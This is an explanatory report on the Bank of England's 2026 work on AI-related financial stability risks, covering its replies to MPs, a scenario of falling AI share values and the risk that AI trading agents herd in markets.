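- The Bank was analysing a range of ways in which investment in AI, and its development and adoption, could affect the economy and the main financial markets. The results would help make sure that its stress tests, including system-wide exercises, allowed for a wide range of outcomes.
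- It was "working to incorporate AI scenarios into various forms of cyber and operational testing". Breeden gave no date and named no particular test. The scenario that the Bank confirmed in November for the 2027 CORST is the clearest result so far.
- With authorities in other countries, it was developing simulations of markets in which AI agents trade, to find out when they might herd and make a crisis worse. The work could also look at remedies, such as building public policy aims into the goals that firms give their agents.

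An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Firms could use these scenarios in their own tests.

Breeden also discussed the risk that a sharp fall in the value of AI companies could harm financial stability, which the FPC had first warned about in October 2025. This risk lies outside the four channels, which all concern AI used by financial firms, their suppliers or their attackers. She wrote that the danger to the UK would grow if AI developers borrowed more to pay for data centres and other equipment, as forecasts suggested they would. She also mentioned a related risk to companies that AI might displace. Private credit funds had lent heavily to software companies, whose shares had fallen early in 2026, partly because of news of rapid advances in AI.

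The committee wanted firms to be readier for market shocks caused by AI, and the Bank's promises cover only part of that request. Cyber and operational tests make firms prepare for attacks and failed systems rather than market shocks. The scenario analysis covers markets, but Breeden presented it as a guide to the Bank's own thinking, and a pension fund learns little about its own weaknesses from a study in which it takes no part. In the first SWES, by contrast, the Bank could show fund managers that they were counting on repo loans which the banks did not intend to make. The simulations may show how herding starts, but they too give firms no practice in responding to it. Breeden promised that the Bank's thinking about AI would inform its system-wide tests, but not that any of those tests would focus on AI.

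The Bank had a reasonable case for stopping there in April. It was already running the private markets SWES, and if few firms let AI agents trade, most participants in a test would have to guess how such agents would behave. But delay is risky. If the use of AI agents grows as quickly as the FPC thinks it might, and the Bank waits until they are common to begin, a test as long as the first SWES could deliver its findings long after firms needed them.

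### The replies from the FCA and the Treasury

The committee published all three replies on 16 April. The FCA and the Treasury also rejected the "wait and see" label, according to Wiles's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The FCA argued that its existing rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection apply to AI. It pointed to a year of discussions with industry and to its review of how AI will change retail financial services into the 2030s, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA was also looking for new ways to help protect the country from attackers who use AI.

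Neither summary mentions a stress test by the FCA, although the committee had addressed that recommendation to both the FCA and the Bank. The FCA offers two kinds of AI testing. In its "supercharged sandbox", firms can experiment with AI using realistic data and powerful computers that the FCA provides. In "live testing", they try out AI systems with the FCA's support. Jessica Rusu of the FCA told MPs in October that more than 132 firms had applied for the sandbox and about 50 for live testing. These schemes help a firm find out whether its new product works, but they are not designed to show what happens to a market when many firms' products react to the same shock.

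The Treasury said that it also wanted the risks of AI managed, and that existing rules already required firms to manage them. It disagreed with the committee mostly about suppliers. Since the rules for the critical third parties regime were completed in November 2024, the Treasury has been able to designate companies whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can then oversee the services those companies provide to finance. The Treasury had designated none by April 2026. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, said that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions during the year but would not say which companies it was considering, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

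Hillier said that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". The Treasury seems to have acted soon afterwards, because by mid-July four companies were due to enter the regime. Overseeing suppliers could make a stress test more useful, though it does not replace one. To work out what would happen if a widely used AI model failed, the Bank needs to know how the supplier would restore it, and banks may not be able to tell it.

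### The hearing of 14 July 2026

The Treasury Committee returned to AI at a regular hearing on financial stability, recorded in its *Oral evidence* (2026). Andrew Bailey said that the conflict in the Middle East and the new risk of cyberattacks using frontier AI were the two main reasons why the danger to financial stability had increased since January. The cyber risk had emerged after Breeden's reply, and Bailey traced it to Mythos, a model whose abilities had surprised even its developers, the American company Anthropic, in April. When Jim Dickson, an MP, asked whether enough staff still worked on climate risk, Bailey said that the Bank had to put people where the risks were, and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly".

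Bobby Dean, another MP, reminded Bailey that regulators had told the inquiry their existing rules were fine, and asked if he still thought so. Bailey did not answer directly. He distinguished cyberattacks from the risks of banks' own use of AI, and called the committee's report "very helpful and very good" on the latter. He thought trading by AI agents was still "more talk than actuality", partly because nobody had settled who would be legally responsible if an agent broke its instructions. He thought the bank would probably be responsible, but said he was not a lawyer, and Grady asked him to follow up in writing.

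Nobody at the hearing raised the January recommendation on AI stress tests. The Bank's witnesses spoke at some length about the private markets SWES, and Randall Kroszner, an external member of the FPC, said that participants valued it because it gave them data they had not had before. The only AI test mentioned was in an answer about the risk of an AI bubble. Bailey told Dean that the Bank had "run a stress exercise that looked just at this question", in which the bursting of the bubble reduced UK growth. The shock in that exercise comes from investors losing faith in AI companies. The committee had asked in January about shocks set off by automated systems, and by July the Bank had not announced any test of such shocks with financial firms.

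## A fall in AI company values: the Bank's scenario of July 2026

### How a fall in AI shares could reach UK borrowers

Most of the large companies whose value depends on AI are in the United States and East Asia, so a fall in their value would affect the UK indirectly, through financial markets and trade. The Bank of England described these effects in its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, and its staff estimated their size in July 2026.

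The route begins with share prices. A share is worth what investors expect to receive from the company's future profits, less a discount for waiting and for risk. If those payments grow steadily, a standard formula gives the share's value as next year's payment divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. Suppose an AI company will pay £5 a share next year, investors require a return of 8%, and they expect growth of 5% a year indefinitely. The share is worth 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about £167. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or £100. The price falls by 40% even though the company's current earnings have not changed.

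Real valuations are more complicated, but this is why the Bank worries about shares whose price depends on profits many years away. In December it gave examples of news that could change investors' minds, including a disappointing new model, a survey showing that few people use AI, and poor company results.

The fall in shares would then affect credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments. Lenders would probably ask AI companies for more first. If the fall made investors nervous more widely, they would also ask for more from other companies, including British ones that have nothing to do with AI. When spreads rise by 350 basis points, a company that refinances £100 million of debt pays an extra £3.5 million a year. Banks also raise money in these markets, and would pass on some of their higher costs to borrowers. Forced sales by investors who had borrowed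 to buy shares would make share prices fall further.

Banks could also lend less because they had lost money on loans to AI companies or to private credit funds that had lent to those companies. Falling share prices could also hurt the UK more slowly, by reducing American consumer spending. Shares make up 34% of US household wealth, up from 20% at the time of the 2008 crisis, and Bank staff attributed about a tenth of the growth in US consumer spending since the start of 2024 to rising share prices. If Americans spent less, British exporters would sell less, and UK banks would lose more on their American loans. British households own fewer shares directly, so the Bank expected a smaller effect on their spending.

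### From shares to debt, December 2025 to July 2026

In December 2025, AI companies made up 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from 26% in 2022. The index accounts for about half the value of all the world's shares. US shares were close to their most expensive since the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s, by one measure that compares prices with past profits.

Even so, the Bank of England did not think that a fall in AI shares would necessarily do severe damage at that point. AI companies had paid for most of their investment from profits and by selling shares. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but a lender who isn't repaid may be unable to pay its own creditors, which spreads the losses. The Bank was concerned about the following years because industry estimates put spending on AI infrastructure at more than $5 trillion over five years,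 with about half the money coming from outside investors, mostly as debt. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, took a similar view in *Financing the AI boom*. They judged the risks to financial stability moderate, provided that AI companies met investors' high expectations for profits.

The borrowing then grew much faster than expected. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle did most of it. These large technology companies, known as hyperscalers, pay for most AI data centres. In December, analysts expected them to invest a little under $600 billion in 2028. By July, analysts expected more than $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England's report that month. The hyperscalers sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

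AI companies' share of existing debt still looked small at the end of 2025, when they accounted for 3% of outstanding dollar bonds rated "investment grade", meaning that rating agencies consider the companies fairly safe. But they accounted for more than 15% of the new bonds sold in that market by early May 2026. The contrast was sharper among riskier companies, which issue "high-yield" bonds. AI companies made up 1% of an index of these bonds at the end of 2025, but 41% of new US high-yield borrowing in 2026, excluding companies that were only replacing old debt. The July report also includes an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

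Investors were also borrowing more to buy the shares. Banks' lending to hedge funds against shares had grown by around 40% in a year, to a record, and the funds had concentrated more of their bets in sectors such as semiconductors. Small investors had put money into exchange-traded funds that use borrowing to multiply the daily gain or loss on a group of shares. These funds buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, which exaggerates both movements. However, they totalled only around $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds.

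The Bank judged in July that the modest stock of debt had so far limited the risk, but that this was "changing at pace". It had little evidence yet that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. Investors had bought the new bonds readily, and spreads remained low. Low spreads are reassuring for now, but they could rise a long way if investors change their minds.

### Hidden debts, circular deals and ageing chips

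Some of the debt does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. Typically, a separate company borrows the money, builds a data centre and leases it to the technology company, whose rent repays the lenders. The Bank of England's example from 2025 is Beignet Investor, which issued $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. The safety of such a loan depends on the lease and any guarantees. If a lease ran for five years and the debt for twenty, the lenders would depend on the tenant renewing the lease or on another tenant taking the building.

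*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS study, found in October that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals were funding a rising share of AI investment. Banks and funds may also sell the loans or package them into securities for other investors, and the Bank acknowledged in December that it is hard to trace who would ultimately bear the losses.

A second weakness is circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. If investors then value the chip maker as though those sales would continue, its share price depends partly on its own willingness to keep investing. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that other AI companies provided 55.2% of the investment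 that AI companies received between 2021 and 2025. In deals between two AI companies, 46.4% of the money went to a company that was also the investor's customer or supplier.

Such deals can make commercial sense, because a developer needs a secure supply of chips and a chip maker may understand a developer's prospects better than a bank does. But they also make the companies financially dependent on one another. A lender with loans to a developer, a chip maker and a data centre owner might believe it had spread its risk, even though all three depended on the same few customers.

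The third problem is that AI equipment may wear out or become obsolete before its owner has repaid the debt. If a company borrows £100 million to buy chips and repays £10 million a year, but the chips are obsolete after five years, it still owes £50 million and has nothing of value to sell. Lenders have mostly avoided this so far because the long-term debt, often for more than ten years, has mainly paid for buildings and their facilities. But a building that can't power or cool the latest chips may also lose its value early. The Bank of England's July report cites a JP Morgan estimate that companies may need more than $2 trillion for AI chips alone over the next five years. Most investors who buy corporate debt prefer to lend for longer than a chip lasts. The evidence on how long chips last is mixed, because better ones arrive quickly but shortages have kept older ones in demand.

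### What the staff scenario found

In July, the Bank of England published a hypothetical scenario in which its staff combined the falls in shares and bonds. In it, US investors decide that AI will raise productivity and profits less than they had thought. US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads rise by 350 basis points, and the dollar falls and stays low. UK output drops by 2.2 percentage points.

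The Bank attributed about 36% of that drop to share prices and about 50% to credit spreads, which works out as follows:

- Lower share prices take away about 0.8 points (0.36 × 2.2).
- Higher credit spreads take away about 1.1 points (0.50 × 2.2).
- Everything else, presumably including weaker trade and the lower dollar, takes away the remaining 0.3 points.

The rise in the price of credit would therefore do the UK more harm than the fall in share prices, although the latter would get most of the attention. The Bank concluded that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly.

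A 45% fall also implies losses beyond AI companies. Those companies now make up around half of the S&P 500, so if they lost 60% of their value and other shares held steady, the index would fall by 30%. For the index to fall by 45%, the other half would have to lose 30% as well. The scenario therefore includes a general loss of confidence. This is reasonable because, by the Bank's measure, even US shares outside the 30 companies most affected by AI were about as expensive as at any time since 2007.

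The falling dollar deepens British investors' losses. If, for illustration, the dollar lost 10% against the pound, a British pension fund's American shares would fall by about 50% in pounds rather than 45%. In 2008 and 2020 the dollar rose as frightened investors bought it, which reduced such losses.

The Bank published only the headline results, so some important choices are unclear, including how it measured the 2.2 points. Such estimates usually compare output with what it would otherwise have been. If this one does, and the economy would otherwise have grown by 1.5% over the six quarters, output would end up about 0.7% below where it started, which is a mild recession. Andrew Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that "you might expect some adjustment in interest rates" after such a shock, but he did not say how much adjustment the exercise had allowed for. If the 2.2 points already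 include the effect of large rate cuts, the underlying shock is bigger than it looks, and the Bank would have less room to help if inflation were high at the time.

### Whether earlier bank tests cover the shock

The Bank's main conclusion was that its 2025 bank capital stress test and its 2024 desk-based test, both of which banks had come through, "encompassed" the economic effects of the AI scenario. It gave no supporting figures from the 2024 test, so the comparison rests mainly on the 2025 one.

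| | AI scenario, July 2026 | Bank capital stress test, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Investors expect less from AI | Geopolitical conflict, costly energy and broken trade links |
| US share prices | Down 45% | Down 57% |
| Corporate credit spreads | Up 350 basis points | Up to the peaks of the 2008 crisis period |
| UK output | Down 2.2 points | Down 5% |
| UK government bonds | The market keeps working | Ten-year yield up 210 basis points at its peak |
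| Banks' main capital ratio | No separate figure | Down from 14.5% to 11.0% |

The Bank's conclusion about size is sound. Every shock that can be compared is larger in the 2025 test, and the gap in output is wide. The staff figures allow a rough estimate. If a 350 basis point rise in spreads reduces output by 1.1 points, and the effect is proportional, a 600 basis point rise would reduce it by about 1.9 points. That would bring the total fall to 3.0%, still well short of the 5% in the 2025 test. In a real crisis the damage would probably grow more than proportionally, but the gap leaves a good deal of room for that.

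At the low point of the 2025 test, the banks also still had around £60 billion more capital in total than their minimum requirements and the buffers for large banks, according to the Bank of England. They lost £112 billion on loans over the test's five years, and falling markets cost them £35 billion in the first year, before counting their investment banks' earnings. Barclays' capital ratio fell to 9.3%, against a minimum of 7.2%, while the ratio at Nationwide, which is mostly a mortgage lender, fell to 14.5%, against a minimum of 6.5%.

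This scenario differs from the Bank of England's 2025 stress test more in its cause than in its size. In the 2025 test, the Bank raises interest rates to fight inflation. Higher rates push borrowers into default and reduce the value of the bonds that banks hold, but they also raise banks' income from lending. After a fall in AI shares, the Bank would more likely cut interest rates. Banks would then earn less on each loan, but fewer borrowers would default and government bonds would probably gain value. On balance, the 2025 test still looks harder for banks.

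A more serious gap is that the 2025 test used banks' positions at the end of December 2024, before most of the AI borrowing took place. Even with a severe enough recession, it would miss losses on loans made after that date. The Bank estimated that new lending to AI companies through private credit and similar markets tripled between 2023 and 2024, then grew again to almost $100 billion in 2025, with investment banks among the biggest lenders. Growth in 2026 has been faster still.

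UK banks may be able to absorb the losses. If they had since lent a hypothetical £50 billion to AI companies and their suppliers and lost 13% of it, the loss would be £6.5 billion, about a ninth of the £60 billion. The 13% is the loss rate the 2025 test produced for loans to heavily indebted companies. But those borrowers were varied, and companies that supply, finance and buy from one another could default together, at a higher rate. The losses could also fall on just one or two banks. In July the Bank warned financial firms that they might not know the full extent of their direct and indirect exposure to AI.

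The 2025 test also required banks to assume that they would keep lending to sound borrowers, and total lending to UK households and businesses grew by more than 6.5% over the test's five years. The test therefore showed that banks could keep lending in a crisis, but they may not choose to. The Bank has found banks reluctant to run down their buffers, most recently during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since half the damage in the AI scenario comes from more expensive credit, banks that were reluctant to lend would add to it.

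### The assumption about government bonds

In the staff scenario, the markets for US and UK government bonds continue to function well. The Bank of England acknowledged that if these markets had come under pressure, the consequences for financial stability "could have been more significant". The 2025 test examined whether banks could bear a fall in the price of gilts, but not what would happen if sellers could not find buyers, as in 2022.

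Government bonds would probably hold up, because investors who sell shares in a panic usually buy safer assets, and government bonds are the obvious choice. The gilt market also kept working through the volatile spring of 2026.

But an AI shock could weaken government finances directly. Investors expect AI to make economies grow faster, which would make large public debts easier to bear. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year, pays 4% interest, and has a budget that balances before interest. If the economy grows by 4% a year in cash terms, the debt stays at 100% of output. If growth slows to 3%, that ratio rises by about one percentage point a year. A loss of faith in AI could therefore make investors doubt government debt just when they would normally buy it for safety. In the staff scenario, public debt does rise relative to output, but bond markets absorb it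 without trouble.

The other danger is that the same hedge funds hold both AI shares and government bonds. If they lost heavily on the shares, they might have to sell gilts or US government bonds to raise cash. According to the Bank of England's December 2025 report, a small number of hedge funds accounted for more than 90% of net borrowing in the gilt repo market, much of it for very short periods. A few large funds could therefore spread losses from technology shares to the gilt market. The published scenario does not include an estimate of how much they would sell.

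At a press conference on the July report, Bailey said that investors were borrowing more in financial markets and that the banking system was resilient. He called these two strong messages that "go in different directions" (Bank of England, *fsr press conference transcript july 2026*, 2026). The comparison with earlier tests supports the second message but provides little information about the first.

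### The case that AI companies are worth their price

None of this requires AI shares to be overpriced, and there is a reasonable case that they are not. The largest AI companies earn a great deal, unlike many dotcom companies, which had hardly any profits. Bailey said in December 2025 that the AI companies "have got positive cash flows, they are not created on hope", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC, told the Treasury Committee in July that very strong earnings had accompanied the rise in AI shares, and that it was "not clear that it is necessarily a bubble".

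The technology has also improved faster than many experts expected, and the Bank has said that profits could be higher than investors forecast. Most hyperscalers have low debts relative to their size and credit ratings of AA− or above. Some have raised money by selling shares instead of borrowing, which leaves them safer if their revenue disappoints. Alphabet sold nearly $85 billion of new shares in the second quarter of 2026.

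Bailey's cash flow argument has weakened since he made it. The hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell in the first half of 2026, and analysts expected it to fall further. The companies therefore depend more on investors' willingness to lend. Strong profits today also do not guarantee the growth built into share prices. At the same hearing, Bobby Dean cited a JP Morgan estimate that the industry would need revenue of about $650 billion a year to earn a reasonable return. Blyth did not think this was physically impossible, but said shortages of power, cooling and planning permission could all hinder it.

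A price can also be fair and still fall a long way. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of being worth £150 and a 40% chance of being worth £50. A fair price today is £110. If the share turns out to be worth £50, it loses about 55% of its value, even though £110 was a fair price. So the Bank can run a severe scenario for AI shares without deciding whether they are in a bubble.

The staff scenario covers only a case in which AI falls short of expectations. Very rapid improvement in AI could also carry risks, because the companies that AI companies displace may default on their loans even if the AI companies deserve their valuations.

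### The Bank's view in October and November 2026

At the end of August, in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, Bailey listed "stretched asset valuations" in AI among the financial system's weak points, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026). On 1 October he told the BBC that "you could see some correction of asset prices at some point", as Dina reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026). His example was Netscape, which was an early leader of the internet boom but no longer exists. The Bank had already counted about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide by early September, more than twice the total for 2025.

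In a speech published on 9 November, Bailey described several ways the boom could go wrong. Investors might expect too much profit even from an AI that works well. The profits might be as large as expected but arrive late, as they did with earlier technologies such as electricity. Investors might have priced rival companies as though all would win. Or the public might lose trust in AI. He did not say there was a bubble, and said "bubble spotting is an imprecise science", according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*.

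The second possibility is especially difficult for lenders. A shareholder who is right about AI but ten years early can wait if the company survives, but a company whose debts fall due in year five needs either the revenue by then or a lender willing to extend the loan.

Shortly before the Bank published its next Financial Stability Report on 26 November, share prices fell in a smaller version of its scenario. Companies on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion of their combined value in a single week, then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank found that some hedge funds had made the falls larger by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets were barely affected. Prices remained high by some measures afterwards, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*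 (2026).

In November the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and around 8% of all borrowing by investment-grade companies. Together with chip makers and data centre operators, they were borrowing more than the UK government. In July the Bank had seen little sign that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow, but by November it thought their demand for money might be helping to push up interest rates around the world, as Morningstar reports. If so, the AI boom is already affecting UK borrowers slightly, even without a fall in share prices.

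The Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. This figure includes leases, promises to buy equipment and guarantees as well as ordinary debt, and covers SpaceX in addition to the usual five companies (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). It is not a forecast of losses. Much of the money would fall due over many years, and companies with large profits could pay it from their normal income. But leases and guarantees remain in force when revenue disappoints, so a company that cancels future data centres still has to pay rent on the ones it already leases.

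More broadly, the Bank worried that trouble in one place was more likely to spread because AI companies now raised money in so many markets and had so many ties to one another. It expected them to need even more money in 2027. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reports an estimate of $10.3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment by 2032.

In November the Bank also discussed the markets that had held up in the staff scenario. It said that in a more severe shock than that month's, losses on shares could lead international investors to cut their positions elsewhere, including in government bonds. It had not published a version of the AI scenario in which this happens.

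## AI agents in trading and payments: the concern of 2026 and the evidence

### Breeden's speech in Sintra

The July scenario begins with investors changing their minds about AI companies. The Bank of England also worries about AI systems doing the investing. Sarah Breeden set out this concern on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could "amplify volatility in stress" if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers. The risk would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy aims.

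Suppose two pension funds and a hedge fund each give an AI agent some bonds to manage and tell it to avoid large losses. The government then publishes a surprisingly high inflation figure. All three agents predict that bond prices will fall, so they sell within seconds. Each has followed its instructions, and each sale might be sensible on its own. But together the sales push the price down, which gives other agents a reason to sell.

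Breeden did not explain why agents would respond alike. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, says they would because they are trained in similar ways on similar data, and the FPC had made much the same point about trading models in 2025. Human investors herd too, but Constantin notes that they hesitate, disagree and panic at different speeds. Those delays give buyers time to appear.

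In a May 2024 speech summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), FPC member Jonathan Hall gave an early version of the committee's warning about trading models that act alike or learn to profit from turbulence. In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 12 November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall had again warned about AI, saying autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning other traders' readiness to buy and sell. These statements are compatible because the 2025 one described current risk, while the other two concerned possible future risks.

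The Bank's view of its own rules has changed more. In her April letter to MPs, Breeden argued that existing rules cover AI because they apply to any technology. In Sintra she said that regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift in the Bank's approach.

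She also doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does. Someone who needs 30 seconds to check an order can approve 120 an hour, while a fast trading program can send that many in a second. A firm could require approval only for large orders, but then a thousand small, unchecked orders could do as much damage as one large one.

### Why similarity matters more than the average

Suppose 100 trading agents each have a 10% chance of selling on any given day. On average ten sell, however alike the agents are, but their similarity affects how far the daily number varies from ten.

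The standard deviation measures the typical size of these swings. It is the square root of the variance, which for the number of sellers is:

Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

Here N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of selling, and r is the correlation between the decisions of any two agents. When r is 0, knowing what one agent did doesn't help predict what another will do, and when r is 1, all the agents do the same thing.

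The first part of the formula, Np(1−p), is the variance when the agents act independently. Here it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The part in square brackets multiplies that variance to account for the agents' similarity. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, which raises the variance to 454.5 and the standard deviation to about 21. The effect is large because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

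| Correlation between agents | Average number selling | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 30.0 |

A correlation of only 0.1, which would be hard to notice by watching two agents, more than triples the swings.

Agents' decisions have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, each agent has a 71% chance of following a shared signal and otherwise decides alone. Suppose the signal is to sell on one day in ten. About 74 agents then sell on those days, and about three sell on the other days. If the agents were independent, about ten would sell on an average day, and more than 20 would sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. The market with similar agents therefore looks calmer on most days, and a regulator who watched it for a quiet week could easily conclude that the agents had made it safer.

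The damage depends on how much the market can absorb. In the first SWES, banks were willing to buy and hold about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds. If each agent in the example sold £200 million of these bonds, the banks could absorb the £600 million from three sellers but not the almost £15 billion from seventy-four.

More agents would not solve the problem unless they behaved differently from one another. With 1,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is about 9.5, or less than 1% of the agents. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 212, or 21% of the agents, the same share as with 100 agents.

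The formula takes the correlation, r, as given, but its real value is hard to find. Agents that run on the same model may act differently because their owners hold different assets and set different limits, while agents from rival developers may act alike because they have learned from the same financial news. The correlation could also be low for years and jump in a crisis, which is when it matters. People's decisions are correlated too. In 2022, LDI funds sold gilts together because they had borrowed in the same way against the same bonds, and AI played no part. For the Bank, the important comparison is between agents and the traders and simpler programs they would replace. Agents would make markets more dangerous only if they raised the correlation or sped up the selling.

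### Kill switches and other safeguards

Breeden said the Bank's work on simulated markets could examine safeguards as well as risks. One safeguard is to make markets more resilient, so that they can withstand agents selling at the same time. The gilt repo reforms the Bank is already considering would help with this, whether people or agents run the funds.

Another, which Breeden had already mentioned in her April letter, is to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. An agent might, for example, maximise its profit minus a penalty for selling into a falling market. If it could save £1 million by selling at once but faced a penalty of £1.5 million, it would not sell. But the penalty exists only inside the program, so a firm that accepted such a rule would lose real money to rivals that did not, and regulators would probably have to impose it on everyone. The rule also could not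 help a fund that had to sell to meet a margin call.

Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges normally stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. A kill switch turns off a trading program and usually cancels its outstanding orders. Firms already have such switches for their own algorithms, so the new part of Breeden's suggestion is a switch for the whole market. She raised it as a question to explore and did not propose a rule.

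A pause in trading would give people time to find out whether the news justified the fall, and would break the cycle in which each agent reacts to the others' sales. But it would also stop anyone who needed cash from selling shares. A fund with a margin call due that afternoon might sell gilts instead, which would spread the trouble to a market that had been working. Traders who expected a pause might also rush to sell before it came.

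A kill switch would be even harder to design for bonds. Most shares trade on exchanges, which can stop matching orders, but corporate bonds and gilts trade mainly through banks and other dealers, and no single operator can halt all of that trading. A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to tell their orders from everyone else's. It could also remove buyers, since some agents would probably be buying as prices fell. These problems are reasons to test a kill switch in a simulation first, as Breeden suggests, and they make it unlikely that a switch would be enough on its own.

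Central banks might use AI agents themselves. Breeden described a possible "digital twin" of the financial system, a computer model of interacting firms that could help the Bank see how things might go wrong. The twin would have to reflect how similar real firms are to each other. If the Bank built all the simulated firms on one language model, they could herd because of that choice, and the exercise would reveal little about real markets.

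### What UK firms let AI agents do

Most firms have so far kept AI away from trading, so all this matters less than it otherwise would. The best recent evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of AI in finance with the FCA. They published it on 26 October, five days after the first reports that the next SWES might be about AI.

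The survey drew responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of these, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the sample and the questions changed between surveys. Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

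The firms reported several degrees of autonomy, and one firm could report more than one:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Number of firms, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

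The most common agents helped with office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. This fits Breeden's statement in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Andrew Bailey had told MPs much the same in July.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not currently allow AI to decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from 13 November.

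These figures offer only limited reassurance. The survey counts firms, not the money they handle. If one of the two firms with highly autonomous agents were a big trading house, it could matter more to markets than fifty small insurers. The answers are self-reported, and the firms that volunteered for the long questionnaire may not be typical. A survey of UK firms may also miss hedge funds abroad that trade gilts.

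Agents also don't need much autonomy to herd. An agent that can sell only within set rules may still sell at the same moment as 50 others with similar rules. People can herd on AI advice as well. If 20 fund managers each ask the same model whether to sell and then place the orders themselves, their firms would report the AI's role as decision support, even though it influenced all 20 sales. The 2% is therefore a poor measure of how far AI already influences trading, and the survey has no better one.

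Adoption could rise quickly too. Breeden told the forum that the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and roughly every four months by 2024. At the later rate, task length grows eightfold in a year. Banks can still choose not to let better models trade, but that choice becomes more expensive if a rival has found that the models make money.

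### Dependence on the same suppliers

Firms increasingly buy their AI from outside suppliers, which provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024, according to DIGIT. Among the systems firms considered most important, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported in that area.

That last figure is better evidence of a risk of breakdowns than of herding. Two funds can rent computers from the same cloud company and run quite different models on them, so their trades need not be alike, but both models would stop working if the cloud failed. Sharing a model is more likely to make the funds' decisions similar, and could also make those decisions change at the same time. If a developer updated its model and the new version rated risky bonds lower, every fund that used it might want to sell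 in the same week. 凤凰网 describes a related danger, in which a supplier's faulty update causes several firms' trading systems to miscalculate risk at once.

Firms may struggle to judge whether they might all sell together. Only 24% said in the survey that they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Almost all the firms that completed the full questionnaire had a policy on AI, but only around half monitored their systems continuously, and a similar share reviewed them periodically. Even a firm that understood its supplier's model perfectly would not know which of its competitors used it, which it would need to know to judge the risk. Only a regulator could easily collect that information. The firms worried most about cyberattacks when asked about risks to the financial system as a whole.

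### Experiments with AI traders

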